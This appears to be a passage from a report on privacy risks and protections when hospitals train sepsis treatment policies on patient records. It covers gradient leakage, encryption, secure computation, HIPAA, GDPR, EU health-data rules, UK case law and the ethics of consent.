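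Suppose a model predicts a patient's outcome by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding a constant. For one patient, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error multiplied by the corresponding measurement, and the gradient for the constant is the error alone. If a hospital sends gradients of 8 for lactate, 110 for blood pressure and 2 for the constant, the server can divide the first two by 2 to get a lactate of 4 and a blood pressure of 55. The same division works on the first layer of many neural networks. Updates that combine many patients are harder to reverse, so hospitals with few patients are more exposed.

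Tables can also leak patient information. In the AI Clinician's scoring method, a death moves an untouched value from 0 to −10. If a server received that change for "no drugs in state 191", its operator would know that a patient in that state had just died.

Zhou and colleagues' totals are safer because there are few of them. With 21 features and five steps, each care unit sends at most about 1,260 different numbers, while its training records hold about 50,000, so the totals can't contain everyone's data. But they have no added noise. If a unit recalculated them after admitting one more patient, someone could subtract the old totals from the new. For example, if the sum of squared weights rose by 6,400, they could tell that the new patient weighs 80 kg.

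Federated learning also gives every hospital the model, often in many versions, and any of them could try membership inference on other hospitals' patients. One defence is for each hospital to add noise to what it sends. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* describes a system by Ono and others in which participants send only noisy gradients. But the noise distorts small hospitals' contributions more, because they have fewer patients to average it over.

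### Computing on encrypted records

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without being able to read them. In a simplified example, a hospital wants a company to add two counts, 6 and 14. It adds a secret number to each, 731 and 268, and sends 737 and 282. The company returns their sum, 1,019. The hospital subtracts 999, the sum of its two secret numbers, and gets 20.

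Real schemes use far harder mathematics and can also multiply, which the Bellman equation requires. Some allow only one kind of operation, some allow a limited number of steps, and the most flexible allow any calculation but are the slowest. In *Encrypted Value Iteration and Temporal Difference Learning over Leveled Homomorphic Encryption*, Suh and Tanaka (2021) chose a scheme with a limited number of steps for a hypothetical customer who rents computing power from a company. The scheme introduces a small error into each encrypted number. They proved a limit on how much this affects value iteration, a standard way to calculate the best policy from a table of transition probabilities, and found minimal effects on three other learning algorithms.

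The Bellman equation also uses the value of the best next treatment, and it is difficult to find the largest of several encrypted values. *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* (2025) avoids this by using a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need the comparison. For single decisions, such as choosing one treatment per patient, *Encrypted Linear Contextual Bandit* (Garcelon, Perchet and Pirotta, 2021) gives an algorithm that handles only encrypted data, and proves that its average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as it makes more decisions.

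*Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* summarises two projects that apply encryption to treatment decisions. Liu and others (2019) encrypt a patient's current condition and the treatment decisions, so that the patient can receive a treatment plan privately. Sun and others (2021) use approximate homomorphic encryption so that a hospital can use an outside server it doesn't trust, without that server leaking or altering health data. Both therefore protect new patients who ask a policy for advice, which most other methods don't do.

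A weaker approach is to train an ordinary neural network directly on the encrypted data. *Reinforcement Learning on Encrypted Data* (2021) tested this on two simple tasks, and the results sometimes matched those from training on unencrypted data. But a network can learn from encrypted data only if the encryption preserves some pattern, such as giving the same state the same code each time. An attacker could use that pattern too, much as in the attack on the tokens that link patients' records between hospitals.

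### Splitting the numbers between hospitals

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many of their patients received a rare treatment. Each splits its count into three random parts that add up to the true number, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others:

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | True count |
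|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 41 | −12 | −23 | 6 |
| Hospital B | 5 | 30 | −26 | 9 |
| Hospital C | −8 | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| Sum | 38 | 20 | −29 | 29 |

Each hospital adds up the parts it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 29, the true total, and no hospital has seen another's count. If A and B worked together, though, they could subtract their own 15 cases from the total and learn that C had 14.

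Computing sums without revealing each hospital's total would suit federated learning. Much of what hospitals exchange in Zhou and colleagues' method enters the final calculation only as a sum across sites, so they could probably keep their individual totals private.

Secure computation also reduces the noise that differential privacy requires. Suppose ten hospitals want a combined count with noise of standard deviation 10. If each publishes its own count with that much noise, the combined count has noise of about 32. If they use secure computation, each can add noise of only about 3.2 to give the total a noise of 10. This works as long as most of the hospitals follow the rules, since any that leave out their noise weaken everyone's protection.

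*Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* points out that neither technique stops membership inference on the finished policy. Encryption can stop an attacker from reconstructing records during training, but a correct encrypted calculation produces the same policy as an unencrypted one. If a recommendation depends on one patient's unusual dose, it will still depend on that dose after the hospital decrypts and uses the policy.

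### Controlling who uses the real records

MIMIC uses a simpler system. Its curators require the course and the data use agreement, and they check who is applying, a step known as credentialing. Choudhary and colleagues say these steps protect privacy but are a significant obstacle for researchers who only want a benchmark.

A data use agreement deters misuse but can't prevent it. Once researchers have downloaded the files, the curators can't see how they are used or protect a copy on a stolen laptop. MIMIC has thousands of users, and any one of them could expose the records by being careless.

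A secure research environment keeps the records on computers that the data holder controls. Researchers log in remotely, analyse the data there, and ask staff to approve anything they want to take out. The European Union is building a system like this for health data. A dishonest user could still recognise a patient on the screen and write the details down, but couldn't copy 17,000 records that way.

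Checking the results is the difficult part. Staff can read a table of averages, and they commonly refuse any figure based on fewer than five or ten people. ICU-Sepsis would probably fail such a check, because its threshold of 20 applies to each treatment as a whole and not to each separate next state. Staff could check the AI Clinician's 750 recommendations one at a time against the number of patients behind each. Nobody can check a neural network with a million weights this way, because each weight may depend slightly on every patient.

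For a neural network, staff would need to test the policy instead. They could run an audit like the one Knolle and colleagues used on diagnostic models, and refuse to release a policy that exposes anyone. They would also need to consider earlier releases, because two tables that look harmless can reveal a patient if the second includes one more person than the first.

Software can help with some of this work. Researchers at SYNTHEMA, a European project that develops synthetic data on blood diseases, have talked with practitioners about semi-automated tools for assessing privacy risk. In SYNTHEMA's *The Role of Automated Privacy Risk Assessment in Trustworthy Medical AI* (2026), Laura Carmichael of the University of Southampton argues that such assessments are only one part of earning public trust, alongside openness, public participation and clear rules on how researchers use data.

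A hospital could combine these approaches by training a policy in a secure environment, adding noise during training, and auditing the policy before release. Several hospitals could do the same with federated learning and secure computation. In both cases, only the noise puts a mathematical limit on what the finished policy reveals.

| Approach | Stage it protects | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
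| Synthetic data without differential privacy | Sharing of records | Near copies of real patients; a leaked generator |
| Synthetic data with differential privacy | Sharing of records, and every policy trained on them | Weak protection if ε covers one step; poor or misleading data; no protection for patients in the public data |
| Public simulator such as ICU-Sepsis | Sharing of records | Exact proportions that rest on single patients |
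| Federated learning | Storage, since records stay in each hospital | Reversible updates; membership inference by any hospital with the model |
| Homomorphic encryption | Outside computing, and the new patient's data | Theft of the key; membership inference on the finished policy |
| Secure multi-party computation | Joint calculation by several hospitals | Hospitals that collude; membership inference on the finished policy |
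| Credentialing and data use agreements | Access to records | Broken promises; stolen copies |
| Secure research environment | Storage, analysis and release | Users who recognise someone; leaks that output checks miss |

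## What does the law require?

Lawmakers wrote most medical privacy law to govern records, before hospitals began training treatment policies on them. The law is fairly clear about who may use patients' records to train a policy, but much less clear about whether the trained policy still counts as patients' data.

Suppose a hospital has records of 17,000 intensive-care stays for sepsis and wants to develop a treatment policy with a company, which will sell the policy to other hospitals. The hospital could train the policy itself and give the company only the trained policy, or it could send the company the records.

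### Using the records in the United States

HIPAA binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle records for them. A hospital may use its records to improve its own care without asking patients, and it can hire a company to help. A policy meant for other hospitals probably goes beyond that and counts as research, for which the hospital has four main routes:

| Route | What the hospital needs | What can stay in the records | Can patients find out? |
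|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A signed form from each patient | Whatever the form covers | Yes, from the form |
| Waiver | Approval from an ethics or privacy board | Whatever the research needs | Yes, if they ask the hospital who received their records |
| Limited data set | A data use agreement with the recipient | Exact dates, towns and ZIP codes, but no names or other direct identifiers | HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to tell them |
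| De-identified data | Safe Harbor or expert determination | Years only under Safe Harbor; possibly exact dates if an expert agrees | HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to tell them |

Authorisation is rarely practical for old records. In the AI Clinician's data, 22.5% of patients had died. HIPAA protects records for 50 years after death, so a hospital would need a signature from each dead patient's legal representative. HIPAA doesn't require authorisation for research that uses only dead patients' records, but a policy learned only from those patients would be useless.

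A board can waive authorisation if the research poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and could not practicably be done without identifiable records. To meet the first condition, researchers must, among other things, have a plan to protect identifying details and destroy them as early as possible. A sepsis project could struggle to meet the last condition, because a limited data set keeps the exact times that the Bellman equation needs.

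The limited data set is therefore the natural choice if the company does the training. In return, the company must promise to protect the records and not to identify or contact anyone in them. HIPAA also forbids a hospital to sell identifiable records without patients' authorisation, and for research the hospital may charge only the cost of preparing and sending them. A free licence to use the finished policy might count as payment.

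Separate regulations called the Common Rule govern ethics review of research that federal agencies carry out or pay for. The rule protects only living people whose identity the researcher knows or could readily work out. If the company trains on de-identified records, the work legally isn't research on human subjects, so the Common Rule requires no ethics review. Hospital staff who use identifiable records under HIPAA often qualify for an exemption, because HIPAA already regulates that use. Federal agencies must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, so the definition could change as linking records gets easier.

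Once records meet either de-identification standard, HIPAA no longer applies to them. The company can keep them indefinitely, combine them with other data, sell them and train as many policies as it likes. HIPAA doesn't bind a technology company holding de-identified data, so the company doesn't break it by working out who a patient is. The main restraint is the company's contract with the hospital, to which the patients aren't parties. Some states have stricter rules, including California, which since 2021 has banned most re-identification of patient data and required contracts that sell or license such data to include the ban.

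### Can American patients sue?

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. They can complain to HHS, which can fine the hospital, but a lawsuit has to rely on some other law. Matt Dinerstein sued under other laws after the University of Chicago shared patient records with Google, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023).

Google and the university wanted to train models that predict patients' medical needs. The university agreed to send Google the records of every adult patient seen between January 2010 and June 2016, without direct identifiers but with the dates of care. The contract barred Google from identifying anyone and gave the university a permanent licence to use the models in its own non-commercial research. Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient twice in June 2015, argued that Google could match the dates in his record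 to his phone's location data.

The court never decided whether the transfer was lawful. It held that Dinerstein had not shown an injury of the kind that lets someone sue in a federal court, and it rejected four versions of his argument:

- **The transfer was itself a harm.** Dinerstein did not claim that Google had identified him, and he could point to no case in which a court had allowed such a claim over anonymised information.
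- **Google might identify him later.** A person can claim damages only for harm that has happened. An order to prevent future harm requires an imminent risk, and the court thought the risk speculative because the contract forbade identification. It contrasted this with stolen credit card details, which thieves take in order to use.
- **He had lost money.** The hospital had not charged a separate fee for confidentiality. Under Illinois law, medical records belong to the provider and not the patient, and a plaintiff can't rely only on what the other side gained.
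- **The university had broken its contract with him.** A broken promise isn't enough for a federal court unless it causes some further harm.

The weakest part of this reasoning is its heavy reliance on the contract. Dinerstein's technical point was sound, because few adults can have entered the same hospital on both 4 June and 25 June 2015, and a company with location data could probably have found his record. The court answered that Google had promised not to try to identify patients and that nothing suggested it intended to.

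Dinerstein also argued that the licence to the trained models made the transfer a sale under HIPAA, according to Midpage's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2020), a summary of the trial judge's earlier ruling. The judge dismissed most of the case for other reasons, including Dinerstein's failure to show economic loss. It therefore remains unsettled, for a sepsis project, whether a hospital sells its records when it accepts a free model in return.

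Patients may do better in state courts. Several states let patients sue a provider that breaks medical confidentiality, and the Seventh Circuit noted that new kinds of state-law claims belong in state courts. But patients would still need to know that their confidentiality had been broken. Knolle's imagined insurer would be unlikely to tell a patient why the premium had gone up.

### Using the records in the European Union

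The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified. The hospital needs a legal basis for using it, such as a task in the public interest. Because the GDPR generally bans the use of health data, the hospital's use must also fall under an exception. The two most relevant exceptions are the patient's explicit consent and scientific research that EU or national law provides for, with safeguards for patients. National laws differ, so the same sepsis project might need consent in one country but not in another. The GDPR also leaves the records of dead people to national law.

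A company can often use "legitimate interest" as its legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out the conditions in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful, specific and real interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that patients' interests and rights don't outweigh it. The company also needs to meet the exception for health data.

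The EDPB also tells regulators to check whether developers considered anonymous or pseudonymised data and, if they decided against it, why. A hospital could probably justify training a sepsis policy on real records, because private synthetic data can produce worse policies. When Gong and colleagues trained policies for simulated mazes on such data, the policies scored well below those trained on the real data.

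In pseudonymised data, codes replace the names and someone keeps the key. Most hospitals would send the company records of this kind, and until recently it was unclear whether those records were still personal data once the company had them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided EDPS v SRB, a case about a failed Spanish bank, in September 2025. According to the Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It collected their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented about Deloitte's involvement.

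In *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. Whether it is personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reverse the coding, either with the key or by cross-checking against other information, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends instead on the position of whoever collected it, here the SRB, at the time of collection.

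In the sepsis project, the records remain personal data for the hospital because it holds the key. The hospital should therefore tell patients that the company will receive the records, even if the company could never identify anyone. Whether they are also personal data for the company depends on what other data it holds. The GDPR might not apply to a start-up with no other data on the patients, but it might apply to a company that also holds phone locations, which could be used to re-identify patients, as Dinerstein feared.

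A European court might also have treated Dinerstein's lawsuit differently. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for distress as well as for financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of data misuse can count as damage. A patient would still have to prove a violation of the GDPR and the harm it caused.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

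In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this idea to the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under its definition, information would be personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*.

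So did many governments in the Council of the European Union, which must agree on the law with the European Parliament. A compromise text of 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the text also appears to have dropped a new definition of scientific research and a power for the Commission to set rules on pseudonymisation. France welcomed keeping the existing definition as the Court interprets it, in comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

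*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that a further compromise on 21 May also left out the Commission's definition, and that the GDPR amendments were still before the Council on 11 June 2026. Until the Council and Parliament adopt a text, the existing definition and the ruling in the SRB case apply. If the Council's version is adopted, the hospital's position on coded records would hardly change.

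### A European system for reusing health records

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records across the EU. Part of the regulation covers secondary use, meaning any use other than caring for the patient. *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*, an unofficial guide, lists training and testing algorithms as secondary uses.

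Today, a company has to persuade a hospital to share its records. Under the new system, the hospital must make them available if a public authority, called a health data access body, gives the company a permit. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital describes its sepsis records for a public catalogue.
2. The company applies to the access body, explaining which data it needs and why.
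3. The access body grants a permit limited to that purpose.
4. The company trains its policy on computers that the access body controls or approves, without taking the records away. It must not try to identify anyone.
5. The company takes out only results that don't contain personal data.

Companies that break the rules can face fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. Permit holders may not use the data to make decisions that harm individuals, such as charging someone more for insurance. That rule wouldn't stop an insurer without a permit from attacking a treatment policy that a permit holder later sold.

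Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation*. The opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so the training data can still include records from patients who opt out after the company receives its permit. National governments may also override opt-outs for certain public-interest purposes, under strict conditions.

None of this is available yet. The European Union set 26 March 2029 as the start date for most secondary use, including use of hospital records, medical device data and death registries, which together cover the data needed to train a sepsis policy. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow on 26 March 2031. A hospital that wants to train a policy in 2026 still has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

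An American company might have to wait longer, because a company from outside the EU can apply only if its country has joined the system or gives EU applicants access on terms no stricter than the EU's. Transfers out of the EU can be limited even when the data are anonymous. The regulation treats anonymous data as highly sensitive if there is a risk that someone could identify the patients by means beyond those "reasonably likely to be used", particularly when the data describe few people. Records of one hospital's rarest sepsis cases, used to train a treatment policy, might be an example.

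### Using the records in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that commercial research can count as scientific research, which helps a company that wants to sell a treatment policy. British hospitals must also respect a separate duty of confidentiality developed by judges, which a project can break even if it complies with data protection law.

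The law assumes that patients agree to staff using their records for their own treatment, or direct care. Giving a septic patient a dose that a policy recommends is direct care, but training the policy on the records of thousands of former patients mostly isn't, because it won't help those patients. The hospital therefore needs consent, truly anonymous data or another legal basis, such as approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. That section allows hospitals in England and Wales to share confidential records without consent for medical purposes when it isn't practicable to ask patients or to use anonymous data. The Health Research Authority decides whether to approve research applications, with advice from an independent group.

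Patients in England can also register a national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, which stops the use of their confidential records for research and planning. If the hospital relied on section 251 approval, it would normally have to remove these patients' records before training. The opt-out doesn't apply to anonymous data or to a study the patient has agreed to join.

Suing over misused records is difficult in practice. In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 2024), Andrew Prismall sued Google and its subsidiary DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose records a London hospital trust had shared with the companies for a kidney app. The trust had not used section 251, and the patients did not know about the transfer.

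English law allows one person to represent a group only if everyone in it has the same interest. Prismall therefore had to show that each of the 1.6 million people had a realistic claim, including the person with the weakest one. That person might have visited the hospital once about something minor and left a record that didn't mention the condition. The judges imagined someone who had already described the whole visit on social media, including a suspected broken leg that was only bruised. Since such a person might have no reasonable expectation of privacy, the whole claim failed.

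The Court of Appeal said its ruling was not about whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that some might succeed. But few people would pay for a lawsuit over one record, and the usual six-year time limit has probably run out for most patients. 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), a barristers' bulletin, concludes that the ruling probably ends group claims of this type.

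A group of sepsis patients would have a stronger case than Prismall's because they would all have been in intensive care with a life-threatening infection. Even the weakest claim would involve a condition far more serious than a bruised leg. However, some of those patients will have talked publicly about their illness, and the judges said that a group claim for misuse of private information would always be very difficult to bring.

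### Is a trained policy personal data?

If the hospital trains the policy itself and shares nothing else, most of these rules matter to the company only if the policy still contains personal data. If it does, the company needs its own legal basis and an exception for health data, and patients may have rights over the policy. Under the European Health Data Space, such a policy could not leave the secure environment where it was trained.

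HIPAA has no special test for models. An American hospital could ask an expert to determine whether the risk of identifying patients from a trained policy is very small, as it can for a set of records.

The most detailed European answer is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, which the Irish regulator requested. It guides national regulators but isn't a court ruling. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warns that these regulators may still reach different conclusions because they don't always agree on what makes data anonymous.

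The EDPB rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous because it contains numbers instead of records. Information about people can remain in those numbers, and someone may be able to get it out. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

1. Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data, on purpose or by accident, by using the model.

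The likelihood of each must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider how unusual the records are, who can get the model, what other information an attacker might have, and how much time and money an attack would take. They should look more closely at a model that anyone can download than at one that only employees can use, but they should also consider what happens if the internal model leaks.

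The EDPB says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios. For a sepsis policy, learning that a named person was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis.

### A policy trained without differential privacy

The AI Clinician's list of 750 recommendations has a good chance of meeting the legal requirements. It holds about 435 bytes of information from 13,666 admissions, an average of about 18 admissions per recommendation. The hospital could check every entry and remove any that depends on a single patient.

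A neural network that scores all 25 treatments is harder to defend. The EDPB suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to model parameters. A network with a million weights, trained on at most the AI Clinician's 246,000 steps, would have at least four weights per step, which leaves plenty of room to memorise patients. If anyone can download the network, attackers can also test it as often as they like.

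The hospital could argue that membership inference isn't a means reasonably likely to be used, since an attacker would usually need the patient's chart, similar records and many shadow models. That argument is reasonable if the attacker needs nearly the full chart, but Knolle and colleagues' tests on emergency records weaken it. Some patients still had high risk scores when the attacker knew only 20 of 64 facts. Those results also show why the EDPB's standard covers every person and not the average.

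The EDPB expects developers to test their models against known attacks and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. If the hospital can't document effective protection, a regulator may find that it has breached its duty to show compliance. The hospital therefore can't rely on the lack of published attacks on clinical treatment policies and would have to run the tests itself.

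### A policy trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy suits this test better than any other protection, because its guarantee applies to each person and doesn't depend on which attack someone uses. The EDPB gives it as an example of a technique regulators should look for. But the EDPB sets no limit on ε and says no single measure settles whether a model is anonymous.

Consider again the employer who knows that a worker was in intensive care at the Boston hospital and so puts the chance of sepsis at 28% before seeing any policy. If the policy's guarantee covers a patient's whole record, this is the most an attack could raise the employer's estimate, leaving δ aside:

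| ε for the whole patient | Highest possible estimate that the worker had sepsis |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 8 | More than 99% |

With an ε of 0.1, the employer would learn almost nothing, so it would be hard to call the remaining risk significant. With an ε of 1, the hospital has a good argument that the risk is insignificant, although a regulator might consider a rise from 28% to 48% significant. With an ε of 8, the guarantee by itself proves very little. The hospital would have to rely on evidence that real attacks reveal much less than the limit allows, which is the same kind of evidence it would need without differential privacy.

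Whether a privacy guarantee meets the legal requirement could depend on its unit of protection. A regulator who read only "ε = 8" for Wang and colleagues' sepsis policy might not realise that it almost certainly covers one four-hour step, and that ε for a full 18-step stay would be at least 144. The hospital's documentation should give ε and δ per patient, include every release trained on the same records, and explain how the developers chose the model's settings.

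Meeting the legal test this way could make the policy worse at treating patients. No study has shown that a sepsis policy trained on real records still works with an ε of 1 for each patient, and the calculation for 17,000 patients suggests that a table-based policy would lose nearly all of its detail. For now, the hospital may find it easier to defend a simple table it has checked, or a network it has tested against attacks and shares only under contract.

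### Could the answer depend on who holds the policy?

The EDPB published its opinion nine months before the ruling in the SRB case. If regulators apply the court's reasoning to models, a policy could be personal data for the hospital, which has the records needed to test who was in the training set, but not for a company that can't run that test. The opinion points towards a stricter result because it considers what anyone is reasonably likely to do, including people who get the model by accident. No court has decided how to reconcile the opinion with the ruling for a trained policy.

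Whether the policy contains personal data also matters if the hospital broke the law during training. If it does, the EDPB says that a company using the policy should check appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and it should be more thorough when the risks to patients are greater. If the policy is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its use, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect the company. A regulator could still punish the hospital, because making the policy anonymous doesn't make the training legal.

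## Is it right to use records without consent, and can a patient withdraw?

The law often lets a hospital train a treatment policy on old records without asking the patients, but ethicists disagree about how much say patients should have. The answer also affects what a hospital should do when a patient withdraws, because correcting a policy already trained on a patient's record is much harder than deleting the record.

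### Consent for each project

One view is that researchers need each patient's informed consent for each project, as they do for a drug trial. The philosopher Thomas Ploug defended a consent requirement for health-record research in 2020. The best argument for requiring consent is that patients have little choice about giving hospitals their information, so they have a strong claim to decide how else it is used. People with sepsis, for example, tell doctors about their drinking or HIV because they need treatment, and they may be unconscious while monitors record other data.

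Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, began giving blood to researchers at Arizona State University in 1990, believing it was for a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration history. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010 and returned the samples.

The usual argument for using old records without specific consent is that getting it is impossible, since many of the patients have died. A hospital could use only the records of patients it can reach and who agree, but those patients may differ from the rest. A 2009 review of 17 studies, led by Michelle Kho, found that patients who consented to the use of their records did differ from those who didn't, but not in a consistent direction, so researchers can't assume in advance how the results will be biased.

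Treatment policies are especially sensitive to missing patients because unusual recommendations can be based on very few cases. The AI Clinician kept a treatment for a given patient state only if it occurred there at least six times. Suppose six different patients each received a treatment once in that state, and 10% of all patients refuse at random. The chance that all six stay in the data is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the treatment would disappear from the policy almost half the time.

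Opt-outs that depend on the outcome cause a different problem, because only patients who survive their hospital stay can opt out afterwards. If 10% of survivors did so, the death rate in the AI Clinician's data would appear to rise from 22.5% to 24.4%. That increase is about as large as the smallest benefit Raghu and colleagues estimated for their sepsis policies. The ranking of treatments would hold if survivors of every treatment opted out at the same rate, but nobody could be sure that they had.

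Ploug rejects the argument that bias from refusals justifies using records without consent. Drug trials also lose people who refuse, and nobody thinks this justifies enrolling them by force. But using a record is far less intrusive than giving someone a drug, so the comparison supports a right to refuse more strongly than it supports a duty to ask everyone.

### Asking once, or letting people opt out

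With broad consent, patients agree once to a general kind of future research, under rules that an oversight body enforces. An opt-out system includes everyone who doesn't object. Both allow research that nobody could have described in advance. For example, a consent form that a Boston patient signed in 2001 could not have mentioned the AI Clinician, which appeared in 2018.

England's opt-out came from a review by Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of confidential health information. The government had asked for a new consent or opt-out model and security standards (National Data Guardian, 2016). Her 2013 review had added the principle that the duty to share information can be as important as the duty to protect confidentiality.

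Critics reply that agreeing to unknown uses is barely agreement. The Havasupai consent form was worded broadly enough to cover much more than diabetes, but that did not reassure the tribe. An opt-out is weaker still if patients don't know there is anything to opt out of. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in which only 16% said a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought none had, and 46% didn't know. In a separate American Medical Association survey, 81% of doctors reported using AI in their practices. These questions were about AI in people's own care, and training on old records is even less visible to patients.

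### A duty to contribute

In 2013 the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues proposed a set of obligations for a learning health system, in which hospitals routinely study their own care to improve it. One is that patients should contribute to that common purpose. Every septic patient gets treatment that doctors developed by studying earlier patients, so it seems unfair to benefit and refuse to contribute, at least when contributing requires as little as letting researchers read a record. The duty doesn't extend to risky experiments, and the framework also gives hospitals duties, such as respecting patients, protecting them from non-clinical risks and reducing health inequalities.

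The argument that patients have a duty to help future patients is weaker for treatment policies than for research in general, because the benefit of these policies is still uncertain. A company may also sell the policy, and a duty to help future patients doesn't obviously include giving a company their records for free.

Patients also don't share the risks and benefits equally. Patients on Medicaid were over-represented among the most exposed in Knolle and colleagues' emergency records, and noise added to protect small groups can make a model's advice worse for those groups. The hospitals that buy the finished policy may also serve richer patients. It would help to let the hospitals that supplied the records use the policy for free, and to test its advice separately for the groups most at risk. Without such measures, the duty puts the most risk on the patients who benefit least.

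Some harms fall on a whole group, including patients who refuse to share their records. Suppose a published policy showed that patients on Medicaid did badly whatever the treatment, and an insurer used this to raise prices for people on low incomes. Someone who had opted out would pay as much as someone who hadn't. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because it is designed to allow conclusions about groups. Individual consent can't prevent it either, which is a reason to give patients' representatives a say in which projects go ahead and what the developers publish.

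### Does the data go where patients expect?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where people gave it. She calls this contextual integrity. To judge a transfer, she asks who sends and receives the information, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves. A patient expects a nurse to pass a blood result to a specialist in confidence. If the same result goes to an employer, the recipient and the terms don't fit the setting where the patient gave it.

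Nissenbaum's test, which compares a use of information with people's expectations, explains why people object to some uses of information they have already shared widely. Consent forms and secrecy can't explain this. The main objection is that expectations reflect the past, so the test seems to count every new use as a breach. Nobody in 2001, for example, expected a hospital to train a treatment policy. Nissenbaum allows a new practice if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one, but applying that standard requires agreement on what medicine is for. A sepsis policy for the same hospital easily meets the standard, while a commercial product sold elsewhere is harder to judge.

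Surveys suggest that patients care who receives their data. In a 2016 poll of British adults for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, about half supported letting companies use health data for research, and about a quarter opposed it. Around one in six didn't want companies to have it under any circumstances. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Americans say they are increasingly concerned about their health data. Polls can't settle what is right, and people answer without knowing much about safeguards, but the results show that a hospital can't assume patients will agree to a company's involvement.

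### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The transfer behind the Prismall lawsuit tests these views. On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, signed an agreement for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The trust sent one batch in October, then a live feed until 29 September 2017, according to the Court of Appeal. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, a phone app that checked test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerted doctors. Streams didn't recommend treatments, so the case is evidence about consent but not about what a treatment policy leaks.

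The trust relied on patients' implied consent to the use of their records for direct care, but Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, rejected this. In October 2016, she pointed out that the trust had only tested a prototype on a small scale, so no clinician had yet used it to provide care (National Data Guardian, 2016). She also thought the trust had made too little effort to tell patients or let them object. Two months later, she told the trust that implied consent holds only where sharing matches people's reasonable expectations (National Data Guardian, 2016), which is close to Nissenbaum's test.

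NHS Providers' *Statement on comments from the National Data Guardian* (2017) reports the trust's view that it had put safety first by testing the app before using it to treat anyone. NHS Providers, which represents hospital trusts, added that new technology needs proper evaluation, which requires clinical data. Caldicott agreed that the purpose was well-intentioned and objected only to the legal basis.

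The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled against the Royal Free trust in July 2017. According to Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017), the ICO found the number of records excessive and concluded that patients couldn't object to a project they didn't know about. A patient arriving at an emergency department would not expect a third party to use their record to test a mobile app. Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* adds that the trust had not assessed the privacy impact before the project started.

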